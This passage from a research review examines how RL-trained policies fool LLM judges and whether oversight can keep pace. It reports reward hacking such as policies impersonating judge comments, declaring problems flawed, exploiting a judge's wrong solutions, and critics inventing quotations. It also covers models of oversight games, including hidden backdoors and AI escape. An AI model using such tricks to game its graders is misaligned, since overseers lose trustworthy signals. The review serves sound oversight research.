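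Writing a solution first helped the 8-billion-parameter judge and slightly hurt the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou concludes that writing a solution first helps every judge larger than the smallest. The table is consistent with this, but it includes a direct comparison for only one of the three larger judges.

Even for the 8-billion-parameter judge, a gap of 0.227 remained. Two correct programs can look very different, so the judge has to decide whether their approaches agree rather than check for an exact match. The gap for a single program had fallen to zero, but selecting from 16 candidates brought it back by picking out programs that the judge still misjudged.

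Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote eight versions of a small program at a time, and the two best went into the prompt for the next eight. After 12 rounds, each run had produced 96 programs. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge. Gozel counted the judge as fooled when a program scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests. The table gives the results of two runs for each task:

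| Task | Fooled with ordinary scoring | Fooled when the judge solved the task first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

For the first task, the program had to merge intervals that touch, such as 1–2 and 2–3. The winning program also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. The judge found the line responsible and described what it did, but misunderstood the task and gave the line as a reason for a perfect score.

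On the second task, the judge's solution was wrong because it accepted malformed input. Training then rewarded the policy's programs for matching that mistake. By the end of one run, the programs passed 66.7% of hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution, while their average score was 0.99. By the end of the other run, they passed 95.8%, so the policy doesn't always copy the judge's error.

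Gozel suggests testing in advance whether a judge can solve a task, which took a few calls per task. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it with ordinary scoring. For this kind of error, the judge's skill at the particular task mattered more than its general strength.

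However, the measurement doesn't fully explain the success on the interval task. A judge that solves a task one time in three would usually commit to a wrong answer, but Opus 4.8's recorded solution happened to be right. Another attempt might have gone as badly as on the duration task. Solving the problem several times and checking whether the answers agree might reduce this risk, but not if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

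The study covers only four small tasks, and on two of them the policy wrote correct programs from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges, although most of the data is public. The same paper surveys 24 default judge setups from eight widely used software packages, and none of them uses the method. Nine tell the judge to work step by step with the answer already in view, much like the prompt that failed in Zhou's experiment. Gozel used a copied typo to trace these nine prompts to a common source.

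### Whether solving first is both a cause and a cure

Zhao and colleagues suspect that solving the problem leads judges to accept worthless responses, while Zhou found that it helps them reject convincing ones. Both can be true because the judges used their solutions differently, but this explanation is an inference that neither paper tests.

A judge that has a reference should compare it with the response. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a fooled judge instead compares the reference with its own solution, which would let it accept a lone colon whenever it solves the problem correctly. Zhou's judge has no reference and compares its own solution with the response, so a colon can't match because it contains no final answer. If this explanation is right, solving the problem is harmless as long as the verdict depends on a match with the response.

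A trained policy's high scores on Arena-Hard's hard prompts fit this explanation. Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own answer first, but then compares the two responses as a whole instead of looking for a match with its answer.

Omni-Judge's instructions require it to extract the student's final answer first, which should make it compare the response with the reference answer. Yet it accepted the response "Thought process:" as correct on 38.6% of MATH problems. It may have written down a final answer that the response did not contain. A program could prevent this by extracting the answer in the judge's place and rejecting any response without one.

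A direct test would be to give Zhao and colleagues' ten contentless answers to judges that write their own answer first, with and without a reference. If a program then compared the judge's answer with the response, the false-positive rate should be close to zero in both cases. If the judge made the comparison itself, the test would show whether its verdict depends on the response.

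## Whether judges can improve in step with the models they grade

Even if today's judges are easy to fool, progress might fix the problem, because each new generation of models supplies a better judge for the next policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, call it natural to train a new model with the previous generation as its judge. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is their term for training against a judge.) There are three versions of this hope:

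- **Equal ability:** the judge is as capable as the policy. A developer can always arrange this by having a copy of the policy grade its answers.
- **A fixed margin:** the judge stays ahead of the policy by the same amount. A large model can do this for a small one, but nobody has a more capable judge for the most capable policy.
- **Retraining:** the judge may fall behind, but developers keep training it on whatever fooled it.

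So far, equal ability has done little to protect judges from being fooled by the models they grade. In Zhou's self-play, where one model was both policy and judge, the judge came to accept 90.6% of wrong answers. One of Wang's runs paired a policy that solved 61% of held-out problems with a judge that solved 60.5%. The judge accepted 56% of wrong answers before training and 98% later. Neither judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

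A judge can be fooled even by a much weaker policy, as gpt-oss-120b was by one with 8 billion parameters. A policy can also surpass a previous-generation judge during training, so it matters how well a judge grades policies that are stronger than it is.

### A model of the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehavior, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model gets an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

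p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G and E_H are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings in that game. A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability, which they measure by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' responses. Their model assumes that a game rating is flat below some minimum ability, rises in a straight line above it and levels off once more ability no longer helps. On the rising part, for a Guard with general rating g and a Houdini Δ points above it, the difference is

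E_G − E_H = c + (m_G − m_H)g − m_HΔ

Here m_G and m_H are the slopes of the two lines, and c is a constant that depends on the game. So even when the gap Δ stays constant, the Guard's chances improve as both models advance if its line is steeper than the Houdini's, and get worse if its line is less steep.

Engels and colleagues fitted the lines to four games. The last column gives their estimated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini is 400 points more capable than the Guard:

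| Game | The Guard's task | Which rating rises faster with ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Guard's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard's (debaters' stays flat) | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behavior hidden in a program | Houdini's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard's (Houdini's stays flat) | 9.4% |

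A judge that picked a side at random would score 50% in Debate, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks next to the others. In Backdoor Code, the steep line for Houdinis mostly reflects programming skill. More capable models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard.

These estimates allow for oversight in stages, a formal version of the hope that each generation of models can oversee the next. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

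Suppose both slopes are 1, the final model is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability. The whole process then succeeds 9% of the time with one stage, 25% with two, 33% with four and 27% with eight. The success rate rises and then falls because smaller steps make each stage safer, but more stages give more chances to fail.

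Engels and colleagues prove that if an overseer has no advantage over a model of equal ability, extra stages of oversight only lower the chance of success. A single stage then succeeds only 1% of the time at a gap of 800 points. Staged oversight thus depends on the old claim that checking is easier than doing, which has to hold at every level of ability.

The staged results are calculations; nobody ran the chain of models. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that one stage's errors don't affect the next, but a model that passed by fooling its judge could carry that flaw into its own judging. In the games, prompts told the models to deceive, and none of them trained against a Guard, so the estimates are little evidence of how fast reinforcement learning finds a judge's mistakes.

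### A judge that the policy overtakes

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with real training. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure results. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

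In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favorable votes was the reward. The judge's approval kept rising during training, but its verdicts became less correlated with the answer key, and the policy's accuracy eventually declined.

The policy had learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed and insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

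The researchers then gave the judge help that improved along with the policy. In their debate setup, one copy of the model writes a solution, and another writes a short critique of it for the judge. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so the critic gains by exposing mistakes that the judge would have missed.

With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy largely kept its peak accuracy. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a policy rewarded directly by the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between those two. The peaks come from only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one answer-key run, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the 2-point gain. They consider the lasting accuracy more important, because a developer without an answer key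 can't tell when to stop training.

The critic probably had to learn alongside the solver, since preliminary versions with an unchanging critic did no better than the baseline. This somewhat supports the hope that help for a judge can improve along with the policy, although the judge itself never improved.

To simulate a less capable judge, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words. Policies exploited this weakened judge faster than the normal one. Debate slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver answer the critique slowed it further. With this extra round, the policy trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round made no difference for the normal judge.

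The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it came to write long critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues consider this the default outcome of debate training. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With the weakened judge, even a word-limited critic invented quotations from the solution. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this because the reward favored attacking every solution.

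Two simpler changes to the baseline made results worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy exploited it faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to a faster decline.

### The gap or the judge's own skill

Weakening the judge in this way makes it less capable and also widens the gap between it and the policy. Either change could explain the faster exploitation. If the gap is the cause, judges have to improve as fast as policies do, but if the cause is the judge's own skill, a judge could become good enough to resist even policies that improve further.

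Wang tried to separate these explanations by comparing pairs of training runs in which the judge with the greater advantage over its policy was the less capable judge. The skill gap here is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, both before training. The table gives two such comparisons, with all judges from the Qwen2.5 family. The steps are averages until training had used up half, or 30%, of the room for the judge's false-positive rate to rise:

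| Policy and judge | Skill gap in the judge's favor | Steps to 50% | Steps to 30% | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 25.8 | 17.4 | 0.816 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 89.9 | 44.8 | 0.414 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 0.975 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37.0 | 22.5 | 0.654 |

If the gap determined how quickly the policy fooled the judge, the 3-billion-parameter judge in the first row should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion-parameter judge in the second. Instead, the policy fooled the smaller judge 3.5 times sooner by the 50% measure, which Wang had chosen in advance. That measure exaggerates the difference, because the larger judge's errors leveled off just below 50%. By the 30% measure, the policy fooled the smaller judge 2.6 times sooner. The other comparison went in the same direction.

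These comparisons suggest that the judge's own skill matters more than the gap, but they don't settle the question. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the judge's AUC correlated with the plateau at −0.69, and the gap correlated with it at −0.30. The 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the two measures may predict the plateau equally well. With only two policies, the measures are also nearly the same, because the gap is the judge's skill minus one of two constants.

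Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy, but the hope that judges can improve in step with the models they grade mostly concerns weaker judges. The only smaller judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, graded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It was fooled about as quickly as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, so this result is no evidence that a gap between judge and policy makes the judge easier to fool. But it is a poor test of a weaker judge, because the smaller model solved problems almost as well as the policy and came from a different model family.

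Both explanations could be right for different ranges. A judge that is well ahead of its policy may depend mainly on its own skill, while one that is behind may face arguments it can't follow. Engels and colleagues' model also allows for this. When the Houdini's line is flat, as in Debate and Wargames, m_H is zero and the formula depends only on the Guard's ability, not on the gap. A proper test would train several policies against each of several judges, with every policy more capable than its judges.

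### Retraining a judge on what fooled it

If a judge can't stay ahead of the models it grades, developers can try to fix its weaknesses as they find them. Zhao and colleagues did this for answers with no content. They had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, such as one saying that we must find the mode, the median and the average. They labeled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 graded answers, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set to produce judges they call Master-RMs.

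The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted only 0.1% of contentless answers. It also judged 94.5% of VerifyBench answers correctly, so it was not just rejecting everything.

Multi-sub RM, fine-tuned from the same base model on the 160,000 graded answers alone, was already hard to fool this way, so much of the improvement didn't come from the new examples. They helped most where that judge was still weak. On one collection of general questions, they lowered the acceptance rate for the most successful contentless answer from 11.5% to 2.9%.

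The fix also covered some attacks that the training data didn't include. Zhao and colleagues made sure that none of the ten test phrases appeared among the added sentences, and the judge rejected lone punctuation marks even though its new examples were full sentences. But none of these attacks contains an answer, and nothing in the added data trains a judge to find one wrong sum in a fluent solution. Zhao and colleagues leave for future work the phrases that come at the end of reasoning, such as claims to have checked the result.

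Other retrained judges have done worse. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, which accepted single characters and gibberish, failed in a similar way on another set of training problems, where using it lowered the policy's performance from 58.7 to 55.5. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that developers tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. It matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. A judge repaired using one set of cases may therefore fail on others.

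Someone also has to notice an exploit before they can train against it. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a trick that the judge always accepts. Reading 300 random responses gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a pattern took hold only after the judge had rewarded it at least 234 times, which would take more than 23,000 responses at this rate. Reading a few hundred responses could therefore catch an obvious trick in time. But if readers recognize the trick in only one of ten cases, they need to read about 3,000 responses for the same chance of catching it, and if it always fools them too, reading more won't help.

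An exploit that the judge misses can also generalize better than a mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's mistakes are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### Training the judge and the policy together

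Some developers update the judge throughout training instead of repairing it afterwards. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares a fixed judge with one that learns alongside the policy. The fixed judge made more and more errors as the policy improved, while the judge that kept learning made fewer over time. Training with the fixed judge also produced worse results on all five benchmarks. A judge that is good enough at the start can evidently fall behind within a single training run.

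Such systems often rely on correct answers. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a policy and a judge in turns. The judge comments on individual steps, but the policy's reward also includes whether the final answer is right. In *$V_1$* (2026), one model learns both to write programs and to compare them, and unit tests decide which programs are correct. The model uses the same programs for both tasks, so it always practices judging on what it currently writes.

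However, the developer needs the judge least on tasks where answers can be checked like this. An essay or a research plan has no answer key to show that the updated judge is better than the old one. A developer could train the judge on mathematics and use it to grade essays, but the training wouldn't include the tricks that fool a judge of essays.

Training the judge and the policy together can also create new failures. *$V_1$* describes a loop that can start if the judging task includes pairs in which both programs are wrong. The model can then earn a reward for judging by writing empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong, so the judge's accuracy goes up because the policy has become worse.

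The risk is greater without outside information. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward signals a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable judge. It also warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. The judge's scores and the policy's rewards would then look stable, as they would if the policy had become good.

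Two recent systems for open-ended tasks try to check the updates. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers should test a judge on responses from the current stage of training, because accuracy on a fixed set doesn't show whether the judge can still tell the policy's responses apart. *HarnessRL* (2026) revises rubrics during training and uses separate model calls to propose and approve each change. A higher reward doesn't show that a revision is good, because an easier rubric would also raise it. When a criterion seems to reward something irrelevant, the system accepts the revision only if it lowers the scores of responses already recorded.

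That check works only after a model has recognized that the criterion is irrelevant. If the model shares the judge's mistake, it won't propose the revision. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than continual updating to keep working as models improve, because debate uses the policy's own ability to help the judge. Their results support this only for mathematics and one pairing of models. The word limits also show that the judge's weaknesses still constrain the method.

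### The cost of better judging

The judge has to read every response in training, so improving it can take as much compute as training the policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the policy used four nodes with eight A100 GPUs each, and the reasoning judge used another four. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. The researchers also stopped at 8 billion parameters for reasoning judges because of the compute required, but went up to 14 billion for direct-scoring ones.

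Pairwise judging took far more computation than scoring each response separately. Eight responses to a prompt need eight separate scores but form 28 pairs, and sixteen form 120. Training with pairwise judging took about six times longer on the same hardware, and the researchers ran no larger pairwise experiments.

Based on the times given in the paper, fine-tuning a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 10% to 20% of a policy run, not counting the labels from the gold-standard judge. A developer could feasibly retrain the judge once or twice during a run, but doing so every hundred steps would take more compute than the run.

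The policy took longer to reach its peak in debate training because only half of each batch trained the solver, and Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable.

These costs encourage developers to use judges that are smaller than the policy or that reason less, but policies exploited such judges fastest in several of these experiments. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more training and better judging. Without an answer key, extra training will seem to help for as long as the judge's scores keep rising.
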